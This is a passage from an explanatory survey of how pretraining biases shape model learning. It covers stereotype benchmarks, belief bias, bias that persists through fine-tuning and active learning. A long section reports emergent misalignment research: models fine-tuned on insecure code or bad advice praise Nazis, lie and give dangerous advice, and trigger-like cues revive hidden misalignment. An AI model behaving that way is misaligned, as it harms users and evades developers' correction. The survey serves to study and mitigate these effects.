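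Other patterns are real but irrelevant to the question. People whose surnames end in "-kov" are more likely to come from Russia, but that doesn't settle where a particular person was born. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) invented 20,000 people and controlled how strongly their surnames predicted facts such as their birth city. As the link grew stronger, models trained on facts about these people recalled fewer of them correctly. The models also made up more answers about people who weren't in the training data, even after fine-tuning that taught them to say "I don't know". Models with a billion parameters did no better than models a tenth that size.

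The made-up answers also became harder to detect, because the models were confident in them. A group of models that included GPT-5 showed a similar pattern on real factual questions. They were more confident when the things named in the question and answer appeared together more often on Wikipedia, even when the answer was wrong. How often two things appear together there is only a rough proxy for a misleading correlation, and the result doesn't show that the association caused the errors.

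Suppose a user pairs "Ivan Petrov" with Russia and "Giulia Rossi" with Italy. Those examples fit both "where the person was born" and "where the surname comes from". A Petrov born in Chicago would distinguish the two rules, but the user can't tell from the model's confidence that such an example is needed.

### Who did it, when the text doesn't say

Stereotypes enter a model's prior in the same way, through words that often occur together. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022) warned that a model may rely on links between gender and occupation when a task gives it too little information. The most widely used test of this is the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), also from 2022. An ambiguous BBQ question asks something about two people or groups that the text doesn't answer, so the right answer is "can't answer". For example, one text contrasts a rich and a poor part of a neighbourhood,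 and the question is which group uses drugs.

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) gives the usual score for such questions:

$$s=\frac{n_s+n_a}{n_s+n_a+n_u}\left(\frac{2n_s}{n_s+n_a}-1\right)=\frac{n_s-n_a}{n_s+n_a+n_u}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of answers that fit the stereotype, $n_a$ the number that go against it, and $n_u$ the number of "unknown" answers. In the simpler form on the right, the score is the share of answers that fit the stereotype minus the share that go against it.

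A model can therefore get a low score by rarely choosing anyone, even if its few choices are heavily stereotyped. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) reports an example from 570 gender questions put to decision models, which choose one answer from a fixed list. One model, pplx, named a person 8% of the time, and 81% of those answers fitted the stereotype. Another, Kev, named a person 13% of the time, and 59% of those answers fitted it. Their scores are almost the same, at 0.05 and 0.02. In the eight other categories, such as age or religion, every model that named someone at least ten times leaned towards the stereotype.

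Current models differ widely in how often they choose a person when a question is ambiguous. The 13 model configurations in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) declined to answer between 3% and 99.5% of such questions. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b declined 95% of them but still showed a significant bias in nine of eleven categories. Across all models and categories, 94 of the 97 biased scores followed the stereotype.

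Wrong answers on BBQ can have causes other than stereotypes. In *Self-Debias* (2026), Qwen3-8B made 89 errors on 1,000 BBQ questions, and about 29% of those errors involved reasoning that relied on a stereotype. Anthropic, one of the leading companies, still ran BBQ on Claude Sonnet 5 in 2026. On broader prompts about bias and integrity, Anthropic found that the model performed much like its predecessors.

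Declining to answer is the right response to BBQ, but many tasks with few examples don't allow it. Suppose a manager labels six CVs "interview" or "reject" and asks a model to label the rest. The candidates marked "interview" happen to be the only ones under 40 and the only ones who know the firm's software. A rule based on age and a rule based on software knowledge both fit these labels, so nothing in the prompt weakens the effect of a stereotype about age on the outcome.

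A direct test of this would give a model a few examples with no connection to any stereotype and check whether it adopts a stereotyped rule. Two recent experiments come close. One of them, *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026), used examples that did show gender. Models looked at pictures of people at work and chose between "his" and "her". Without examples, the error rate of one model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, was 27.5 points higher for women than for men. After eight examples that showed only women, it was 27.2 points higher for men. The examples outweighed the model's default but didn't make it accurate. The model seems to have treated the gender of the people in the examples as part of the task. The effect disappeared when the task was to answer questions about pictures and the answers didn't involve gendered words.

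A model with no stereotype about a group can still form one from a few early cases. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models assign tasks to members of invented groups, so the training text couldn't contain stereotypes about them. The groups did not differ in ability, but the models still sorted them into different kinds of work. They did so more unevenly than human participants, and the effect was stronger in newer and larger models. People do this when they give early results too much weight and stop trying alternatives. Explicitly rewarding the models for exploration reliably reduced the problem, while most other remedies had little effect.

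Stereotypes also vary between cultures, which complicates the idea of a prior over what "people" mean. Farsi, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *PBBQ*, asked 250 people about stereotypes among Persian speakers and wrote a Persian version of BBQ. Some stereotypes were the opposite of those in the American original. For example, BBQ associates creativity with older people, but people in Iran more often associate it with the young. Models showed bias on 12 of the 16 topics, and models adapted for Persian generally showed more. Adapting a model to a community's language may help it understand what people there mean, but it can also bring in that community's stereotypes.

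### Mistakes that people make too

TruthfulQA is a 2021 benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. The best model of the time answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. A larger model imitates human text more closely, including its errors. The experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that much newer models still make confident mistakes, though these are about obscure facts and come from strong associations that are not necessarily popular myths.

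People also make characteristic mistakes in reasoning. Consider two arguments:

- All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. Therefore penguins can fly.
- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

The penguin argument is valid because its conclusion follows from its premises, even though one premise is false. The rose argument is invalid, even though its conclusion is true. People tend to reject arguments like the penguin one and accept arguments like the rose one, which psychologists call *belief bias*. Researchers who study language models more often use the broader term *content effect*, which covers any influence of a problem's subject matter on judgements that should depend only on its logic.

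Language models show the same tendency. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes several studies from 2024 and 2025. In one, models given a choice of conclusions preferred the plausible ones whether or not they followed from the premises. Another extended the result from classic arguments about "all" and "some" to other logical rules. A later paper, *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), still found significant belief bias in most of the models it tested.

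In these cases the models seem to have the correct rule. According to *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), earlier work traced the internal steps of such reasoning and found that models learn a content-independent procedure, but that world knowledge interferes with it. In the terms used earlier, the model represents the intended task, but its world knowledge also affects the answer.

This matters when a user teaches a model to judge arguments. If every argument labelled "good" is valid with a true conclusion, and every "bad" one is invalid with a false conclusion, the examples fit both judging by logic and judging by belief. The arguments about penguins and roses are disambiguating examples. But a user who shares the bias might label both arguments wrongly and so teach the model to judge by belief.

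A human-like error helps when the user wants the model to follow their meaning, but not when they want a technically correct answer. Suppose someone labels photos of an ant, a beetle and a spider "insect". Spiders aren't insects, but many people call them that. If the model starts with odds of 4 to 1 for the zoological meaning over the everyday one, and allows a 5% chance that each label is a slip, the spider's label is 19 times as likely under the everyday meaning. The odds become 19 to 4 for the everyday meaning, or a probability of about 83%. A model with only the zoological meaning would have to treat the spider's label as a slip, and would leave scorpions out if the user wanted an album of creepy-crawlies.

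The same inference would produce wrong answers on a biology worksheet. Knowing that people make a mistake helps a system infer what they mean, but it isn't evidence that they are right. A helpful assistant could sort the photos by the everyday meaning and mention that a spider isn't an insect. A system that only outputs labels can't add that note, so its user needs to decide in advance whether it should reproduce their judgement or correct it.

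For logic, people nearly always want the correction. A research competition held in 2026, SemEval-2026 Task 11, therefore scored systems on both accuracy and the content effect (CE), using a formula that *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) sets out:

$$\text{Score}=\frac{\text{Accuracy}}{1+\ln(1+\text{CE})}$$

A system with 95% accuracy and a content effect of 5 scores 34, while one with 80% accuracy and no content effect scores 80. In the *UFAL-CUNI* entry, language models translate the sentences into formal logic, and a theorem prover, an ordinary program with no knowledge of the subject matter, checks whether the conclusion follows. Human-like knowledge helps interpret the sentences but doesn't affect the verdict, as long as the translation is right.

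### Does later training remove an inherited bias?

Early evidence that fine-tuning may not remove a bias learned in pretraining came from image models. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) planted a bias by adding a small yellow square to some of the dog photos in ImageNet. They pretrained networks on the altered dataset and fine-tuned them for other tasks, using pictures without the square. When they added the square to test pictures, these networks misclassified more of them than networks pretrained on clean photos did. The effect appeared whether they retrained the whole network or only the last layer, but it was stronger when they retrained only the last layer.

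The theorem about starting weights from the discussion of distribution shift explains this. Fine-tuning doesn't change how a linear model responds to a feature that never varies in the new data, so both good and bad priors about that feature survive.

More natural biases also survived fine-tuning. In one experiment, every dog in the pretraining photos appeared with a person and no cat did. After fine-tuning on photos without people, the network was still very sensitive to whether a person was present. Such biases also arise when nobody plants them. Standard networks pretrained on ImageNet associate a yellow circle with tennis balls. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls, they still reacted to yellow circles, while networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did not.

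Salman and colleagues then tried to remove the planted bias by scattering yellow squares evenly across the categories of the fine-tuning data. This worked when they retrained the whole network, but not when they retrained only the last layer. Similarly, a network that had learned to associate men with old age still did so after they retrained its last layer on equal numbers of young and old men and women.

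Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, agreed that models inherit biases but found that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data could correct them, often with negligible loss of performance. The two studies are compatible. Better data can remove a bias if someone knows which feature to vary and training can change the weights that depend on it. A user with ten examples and no list of the model's biases can't rely on either condition.

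Pretraining can also make a network less prone to a shortcut. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) found that fine-tuned networks relied slightly less on an object's position than networks trained from scratch. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) found that after training on the same data, RoBERTa ignored some misleading words that BERT relied on.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested the common view that instruction tuning removes the biases language models acquire in pretraining. They fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on its own instruction dataset and, separately, on the other's. They then measured 32 human-like biases, such as whether mentioning an irrelevant figure of 74% raises the amount a model decides to allocate.

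Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models tuned on the same instruction data, which suggests that pretraining contributes more to the biases. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how neatly the models fall into groups, grouping them by pretraining scored 0.104 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so neither factor explains most of the variation. The comparison also counts differences in size and design between OLMo and T5 as part of pretraining. But the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

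Some of these biases were nearly absent before instruction tuning. On one measure of belief bias, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 −0.03 after pretraining alone. After their original instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most of the models kept the direction of bias associated with their pretraining. They conclude that pretraining creates a hidden tendency that tuning brings out. Testing a model before instruction tuning may therefore miss a bias that appears later.

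In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tracked a simpler kind of default through training. They asked models for arbitrary choices, such as a random popular butterfly, both directly and in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. They call a preference *deep* if it persists in the everyday settings and *shallow* if it doesn't. One version of OLMo 3 chose the monarch every time when asked directly and 93% of the time in the everyday settings. When asked for a random number, it chose 42 in 73% of its direct answers but only 13% of its answers in the everyday settings.

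| Stage of OLMo 3 7B | Prompts with a deep preference | Prompts with a shallow preference |
|---|---|---|
| pretraining only | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| after instruction tuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| after all later training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most deep preferences were already present after pretraining, and later training mainly added shallow ones. Further fine-tuning for variety reduced deep preferences by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3. Vo and colleagues take this as evidence that deep preferences are harder to remove. However, if the model started from the shares in the middle row, each kind shrank by about two-fifths of its starting share. The study also concerns butterflies and numbers, and social stereotypes may behave differently, especially since developers deliberately try to remove them.

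*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested for stereotypes by prompting the pretrained OLMo 3 model and three later versions to write stories about workers in 15 occupations, without stating anyone's gender in the prompts. In the last version's stories, the odds that a worker was a woman were 3.14 times those in the pretrained model's. The instruction-tuning text doesn't explain this increase, since it contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones and mostly associated these occupations with men.

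Even so, the stereotypes persisted. If training multiplies the odds of being female by 3.14 for every occupation, one that was 10% female in the stories becomes 26% female, and one that was 90% female becomes 97% female. The average changes a great deal, but the model still expects far more women in the second occupation than in the first. If a user's few examples leave open whether to sort workers by occupation or by gender, the model can still confuse the two because it links them.

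How much remaining bias researchers find also depends on how they test for it. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews evidence that training on human preferences reduces bias that a model expresses openly but not bias that shows only indirectly. A method in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reduced bias significantly in instruction-tuned models, but they remained much more biased on ambiguous questions than on questions with a clear answer. Later training can also add new biases. In a large set of hiring tests, *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that this training made models better at choosing applicants for their skills and other job-related qualities but 3.6% less likely to hire older workers.

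## What happens when a model reads more into examples than was meant?

Examples can teach a model more than a task, because they are also evidence about what kind of person would answer that way. Suppose a programmer keeps leaving security holes in customers' websites and never mentions them. Customers who find out will probably doubt the programmer's competence or honesty and stop trusting their advice on other things. Similarly, fine-tuning a language model on insecure code can change how it behaves on other tasks, even if whoever chose the examples was thinking only about code.

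Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer an explanation that builds on Andreas's argument about writers' goals. They propose that pretraining teaches a network to speak as many *personas*, characters with traits and aims, such as real people, fictional villains and robots from films, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. They expect training on an example to make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt.

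With $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the answer, an ideal version of this would be

$$P(\text{persona}\mid x,y)\;\propto\;P(\text{persona})\;P(y\mid x,\text{persona})$$

This is the same kind of inference over hidden concepts that Xie and colleagues describe, but its effects outlast the prompt because training changes the weights. The results can be harmless and rather funny. Marks and colleagues mention a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century.

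### From insecure code to bad behaviour in general

In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly in unrelated ones. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and others (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests that the assistant always answered with insecure code. No user had asked for insecure code, and the assistant gave no warning. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

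In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), a model trained on 6,000 examples still gave mostly acceptable answers. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48.

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice has the same effect as fine-tuning it on bad code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on sets of wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Every set caused broad misalignment. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when someone needed money quickly. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same questions did not cause broad misalignment.

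Training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on cartoonish ones, such as advice never to see a doctor. This is consistent with the idea that subtle errors look more like deliberate deception. But the scoring may also have contributed, because it excluded absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on cartoonish errors gave more of these answers.

As a control in the original experiment, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the users' messages to ask explicitly for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request gives the assistant a reason other than malice for writing insecure code.

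Whether the user asked for insecure code can greatly change what the examples imply about the assistant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-meaning assistant would put a security flaw in 2% of its answers and a malicious one in 40%. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 20, so five of them turn odds of a million to one against malice into about 3 to 1 in favour. But if the user has asked for insecure code, both assistants might supply it 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and even 6,000 examples leave the odds unchanged.

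Taken literally, this arithmetic predicts too strong an effect. An ideal learner would be certain of malice long before the 6,000th example, but the real model misbehaved in only a minority of its answers. One possible reason is that other characters explain the code equally well. If "careless about security but otherwise decent" starts out four times as plausible as "malicious", and both would write the same code, the probability of malice never rises above 20%. This is a form of task ambiguity in which the examples leave open who the Assistant is rather than what the task is. Marks and colleagues also think the evidence doesn't quite support treating fine-tuning as pure Bayesian updating.

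### Changing what the examples imply

Developers can try to keep a model from reading too much into bad examples by adding an instruction that accounts for the bad answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and left it out when they tested the model. Models still learned to write insecure code, but showed much less misalignment in other contexts. A control prompt that mentioned writing code but no flaw did not help.

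The method also worked on a dataset in which the assistant only expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these answers caused some broad misalignment, even though nothing in them was harmful. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model picks up malign intent from such answers. They may be right, but few people would have predicted this result, and it is easy to invent a character that explains it afterwards.

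Another of their experiments is more convincing because it controlled what the model expected of a character. They first trained a small Qwen model to answer in German as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob". They then trained it on more German answers. When the prompt for these was "You are a helpful assistant", Bob started speaking German too. When it was "You are Alice", Bob carried on in Spanish. For a model that had never learned that Alice speaks German, the Alice prompt gave no such protection. The new answers spread less when they matched what the model already expected of the character giving them. (A similar experiment with Spanish and capital letters worked well for one character and only weakly for the other.)

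However, the bad behaviour may still appear under certain conditions. Dubiński and colleagues retested several supposed remedies with prompts that resembled the training data. For the mixed datasets and the repaired model in the table, the prompts told the model to format its answer as Python code. For the model trained on explicit requests, the prompts included a note about preparing class materials.

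| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary chats | GPT-4o | near 0% | 0.4% |
| insecure code on explicit request | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

The explicit-request control therefore holds for ordinary questions but not for all. The note about class materials even said that the answer would contain no intentional errors. GPT-4o was much less affected than GPT-4.1, with 0.3% misaligned answers under the same cue. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the cue.

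Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples fully removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. The third row of the table suggests that such a repair does remove most of the misalignment, though a test without cues can miss what remains. The first two rows are more worrying, because a company's training data is likely to mix a few bad examples with many good ones.

### Looking for the character inside the network

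If fine-tuning brings out a character from pretraining, the original network should contain traces of that character. Wang and colleagues looked for them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, then searched its 2.1 million features for ones that became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers.

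One of these, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment. In a separate experiment, they rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona".

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text linked to these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

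Nadaf tried to block the effect in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, first describing the speaker as reckless and then as careful, and used the difference in its internal activity to find a set of "persona" directions. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

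This evidence is weaker than it seems, because removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so there may have been nothing left to spread. Nadaf also took the directions from an instruction-tuned model, so it is unclear whether pretraining created them. The explicit-request control also failed here. Models trained on insecure code gave 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers, and those trained on explicitly requested insecure code gave 4.5–8.0%. The first training step pushed slightly harder towards misalignment when the code wasn't requested, but this difference didn't show up in the finished models' answers.

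### Predicting where the behaviour will spread

Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning varies across questions, and this variation can be partly predicted beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of 32-billion-parameter Qwen models as they read test questions, before any narrow fine-tuning. The questions included 320 about harmful topics and 1,414 that ordinary users might ask. A linear formula using only this activity accounted for 20–50% of the variation in how harmful the answers to different questions became after fine-tuning. Activity in the version that had only been pretrained also predicted how harmful the answers became.

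The formula's predictions may partly reflect how much room each question leaves for a harmful answer. It is easier to give harmful advice about a risky investment than to write a harmful summary of a maths passage. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had another model rate this room from the question alone, and questions with higher ratings got more misaligned answers. The predictions also can't come from the original model alone, since different training sets led to different patterns of misalignment.

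Askin and colleagues also compared subjects with types of request, using 12 training sets that each paired one subject (medicine, finance or sport) with one type of request (advice, tutoring, critique or summaries). Misalignment spread more readily to the same type of request in a new subject than to a new type of request in the same subject. Training on bad medical tutoring, for example, affected financial tutoring more than medical critique. A malicious character ought to misbehave in both, so the persona explanation doesn't predict this difference unless critiques offer fewer opportunities to do so.

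The prompt during training also affects how far a behaviour spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, mention a chatbot whose developers rewarded creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona, after which it began to mention goblins in unsuitable conversations. To study such cases, they trained two small models on four behaviours, including talk of goblins and flattery, under 15 different system prompts each, which gave 120 fine-tuned models. They scored the *narrowness* of each result as

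$$\Delta = B_{\text{train}}-\overline{B}_{\text{other}}$$

where $B_{\text{train}}$ is how often the behaviour appears under the training prompt and $\overline{B}_{\text{other}}$ is its average under the others. A model that mentions goblins 90% of the time under its training prompt and 30% elsewhere has a narrowness of 60 points.

Before training, they also measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default persona, the one it uses without special instructions. Prompts further from the default led to narrower learning, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. So a developer should expect training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" to generalize more broadly than training with a prompt that describes an eccentric character.

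Zhao and colleagues then changed the distance directly by training a model to answer under a "playful" prompt much as it would by default. Behaviours the model later learned under that prompt spread more widely. For flattery, narrowness fell from 26 to 5.6 points. Distance may also partly explain why inoculation works, since the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" is presumably far from the default.

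Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) looked for a numerical rule in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* They fine-tuned five models in many ways to give unsafe or flattering answers in one subject, then measured how often the behaviour appeared there ($p_{\text{in}}$) and in another subject ($p_{\text{out}}$). The two rates were close to a straight line on the bell-curve scale that researchers also use for accuracy under distribution shift:

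$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

The transformation $\Phi^{-1}$ is called the *probit*. If $\alpha$ is −1 and $\beta$ is 0.7, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions would give them to about 16% of DIY questions, and a model that gives them to 90% of medical questions would give them to about 46% of DIY questions.

For all 14 pairs of subjects, the line accounted for at least 90% of the variation on the transformed scale ($R^2 \geq 0.9$). Predictions were less accurate for models that the researchers had left out of the fit, with a median $R^2$ of 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe answers. One model's line relating sport to medicine was much flatter than the others'.

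Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along its line, so the trained behavior spread less only because the model learned it less strongly. Training only the last three layers made the line flatter for unsafe answers, but not for flattery. These tests mostly compare one kind of advice with another, and those are much more alike than insecure code and praise for Nazis. Ordinary image classifiers also produce similar lines, so the line doesn't show that a persona is responsible.

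Generalizing broadly from examples can also be useful. OpenAI mixed a small amount of data showing good traits into a model's reinforcement learning, and the model became more truthful, more open to correction and less deceptive on tests unlike its training. This happened even when the good examples covered a single subject.

### A persona or an ordinary shortcut?

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain emergent misalignment as shortcut learning. People who assemble a dataset can accidentally link the task to a hidden factor, such as a malicious manner or a political slant. The model then learns both the task and the hidden factor, which also appears in its responses on other topics.

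They use this idea to find the factor without knowing what it is. Writing insecure code involves many different skills, which pull the weights in different directions, whereas a shared manner pulls them the same way in every example. After an ordinary round of fine-tuning, the strongest single direction in the weight changes should therefore be the hidden factor. Their method, GRASP, discards that model and trains again, removing from each update $g$ the part that lies along this direction:

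$$g\;\leftarrow\;g-\langle g,\,uv^\top\rangle\,uv^\top$$

Here $uv^\top$ is the suspect direction, and the angle brackets give how much of the update lies along it. In two dimensions, if the suspect direction is (0, 1), an update of (3, 4) becomes (3, 0). The model keeps whatever it had in that direction from pretraining, but fine-tuning can't add to it.

GRASP removed all the misalignment from a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code, while keeping 98% of what the model had learned about the task. In a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it cut misalignment to about a fifth. It also more than halved the political drift of a model trained on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users. The method depends on the hidden factor being stronger than anything the task's examples have in common. If it isn't, the strongest direction may be part of the task, and someone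 has to inspect it and decide whether it is.

The users' requests must have made the difference in the explicit-request control, because the assistant's code was the same in both versions and a network has access to intentions only through text. This fits the persona explanation particularly well. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues instead attribute the result to a different intention behind the dataset.

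The two accounts overlap, since the hidden factor can be a persona, but they differ over what has to come from pretraining. Tan and colleagues trained a model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and it then used Spanish and capital letters in ordinary conversation. A shortcut easily explains this as the same habit appearing in new places. Askin and colleagues got a similar result with a small network trained only on artificial sequences, with no human text. After they trained it to prefer the second of two valid answers on one task, the preference spread to new kinds of input, though much less to new tasks.

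Emergent misalignment involves a further step, because the training examples contained insecure code but no praise for Nazis. The model most likely learned to connect the two from human writing, in which some characters might do both. It seems reasonable, then, to use the shortcut account to explain why a hidden factor spreads, and the persona account to explain which behaviours belong to it.

Both explanations may be incomplete. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on real chemistry answers from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some, and good chemistry answers don't obviously suggest a malicious author. Fine-tuning may also partly erase earlier safety training, but that can't explain all the misalignment, because Wang and colleagues found just as much after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had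 safety training.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour personas explain. The possibilities range from a network that only simulates the Assistant and has no aims of its own to one that has alien aims and plays the Assistant as a role. One of their results counts against the view that a trained model is still a pure predictor of text. In this test, a user promised a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the *user's* text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pretrained model behind it showed no such preference across many versions of the test. The Assistant's preferences may have leaked into other voices, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) adds that the theory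 doesn't predict how coherent a persona produced by fine-tuning will be.

Spreading the same number of bad examples over more subjects can help separate the explanations. If the model treats examples as evidence about a character, misalignment should increase, because bad advice in four subjects is harder to explain as ignorance of one. If broad misalignment is only a by-product of learning each narrow task, having fewer examples of each should weaken it. Nadaf found an increase, which counts against the by-product explanation. It doesn't count against a shortcut, because a manner shared by all the examples is also easier to detect when the subjects vary.

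Changing the pretraining data would be a better test of the persona account. Researchers could pretrain two models, one without stories about villains, and then fine-tune both on the same insecure code. If personas connect the behaviours, the misalignment should be narrower in the model that never read those stories. Marks and colleagues cite a related finding that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to pretraining made the finished assistant behave worse. That finding doesn't show how broadly fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour.

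Fine-tuning might also cause misalignment by damaging a model's ability to keep its characters apart, rather than by moving the Assistant towards a bad character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep each character's questionnaire answers the same as before. If the Assistant still becomes more villainous while the other characters stay distinct, the damage can't be the cause.

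## When should a model ask instead of guessing?

When the labelled examples fit both a shape rule and a colour rule, a model could ask the user to label a blue square. This is the idea behind *active learning*. The user labels a few examples and supplies a large pool of unlabelled ones. The model trains on the labelled examples, picks items from the pool for the user to label, and trains again.

One simple way of picking is the *least-confidence rule*, a form of *uncertainty sampling*. It gives each item $x$ the score

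$$a(x)=-\max_y\,p(y\mid x)$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to label $y$, and requests labels for the items with the highest scores. If the model's favourite label has a probability of 97% for one picture, 80% for a second and 52% for a third, it requests a label for the third.

Active learning often worked poorly with networks trained from scratch. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin and colleagues tested whether pretraining would change that. Their main dataset, Waterbirds, contains photos of birds edited onto land or water backgrounds. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training pictures, so a network could use it as a shortcut, but it matched in only half of the test pictures. The networks began with 40 labelled pictures and chose 320 more to be labelled, five at a time.

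A random choice of 320 would include about 16 mismatched pictures, such as a duck in a forest. The pretrained networks selected far more of these, without any information that backgrounds mattered. They were 11 percentage points more accurate than with random choice, and 25 points more accurate on the mismatched pictures. The networks found the useful pictures here, whereas researchers in the hair-colour study had to make 64 suitable ones themselves.

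The gains were smaller on three other datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Gain over random choice | Labels needed to match random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | tell water birds from land birds | 11 points | 20% |
| iWildCam | identify animals in wildlife-camera photos | 9 points | 56% |
| Treeperson | say whether a photo contains a person | 2 points | 63% |
| Amazon | predict a review's star rating | 1 point | 77% |

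Without pretraining, active learning didn't help and sometimes hurt. On Waterbirds, a network trained from scratch chose pictures to be labelled because they had water in the background, regardless of the bird. Pretraining didn't always make active learning useful. A network pretrained on a smaller collection of photos gained nothing from it on iWildCam, and even the better-pretrained networks gained nothing on tumour slides or satellite images, which look very different from ordinary photos.

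Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps by making both the bird and the background *linearly separable*, meaning that a weighted sum of the network's internal signals is enough to identify them. In a picture of a duck among trees, the duck's features then push the answer towards "water bird" while the trees push it towards "land bird", so the probability ends up near 50% and the least-confidence rule selects the picture. To test this, they trained simple linear classifiers to name both the bird type and the background from the networks' signals. The classifiers were right 40% of the time with pretraining and 31% without (chance is 25%). This difference fits their suggestion, but it seems too small to be the whole explanation.

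The result shows that the pretrained networks represented both possible meanings, but not that they preferred the right one. The least-confidence rule works best when a network has no strong preference. A network that assigns each meaning a 50% probability will be 50% confident about the duck in the forest and will request its label. One that assigns 99% to the background meaning will be about 99% confident that the duck is a land bird. It will skip that picture and request the label for, say, a dim photo of a gull at sea that it classifies with only 70% confidence. The gull's label won't reveal the mistake, because both meanings give the same answer.

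### Letting a model interview the user

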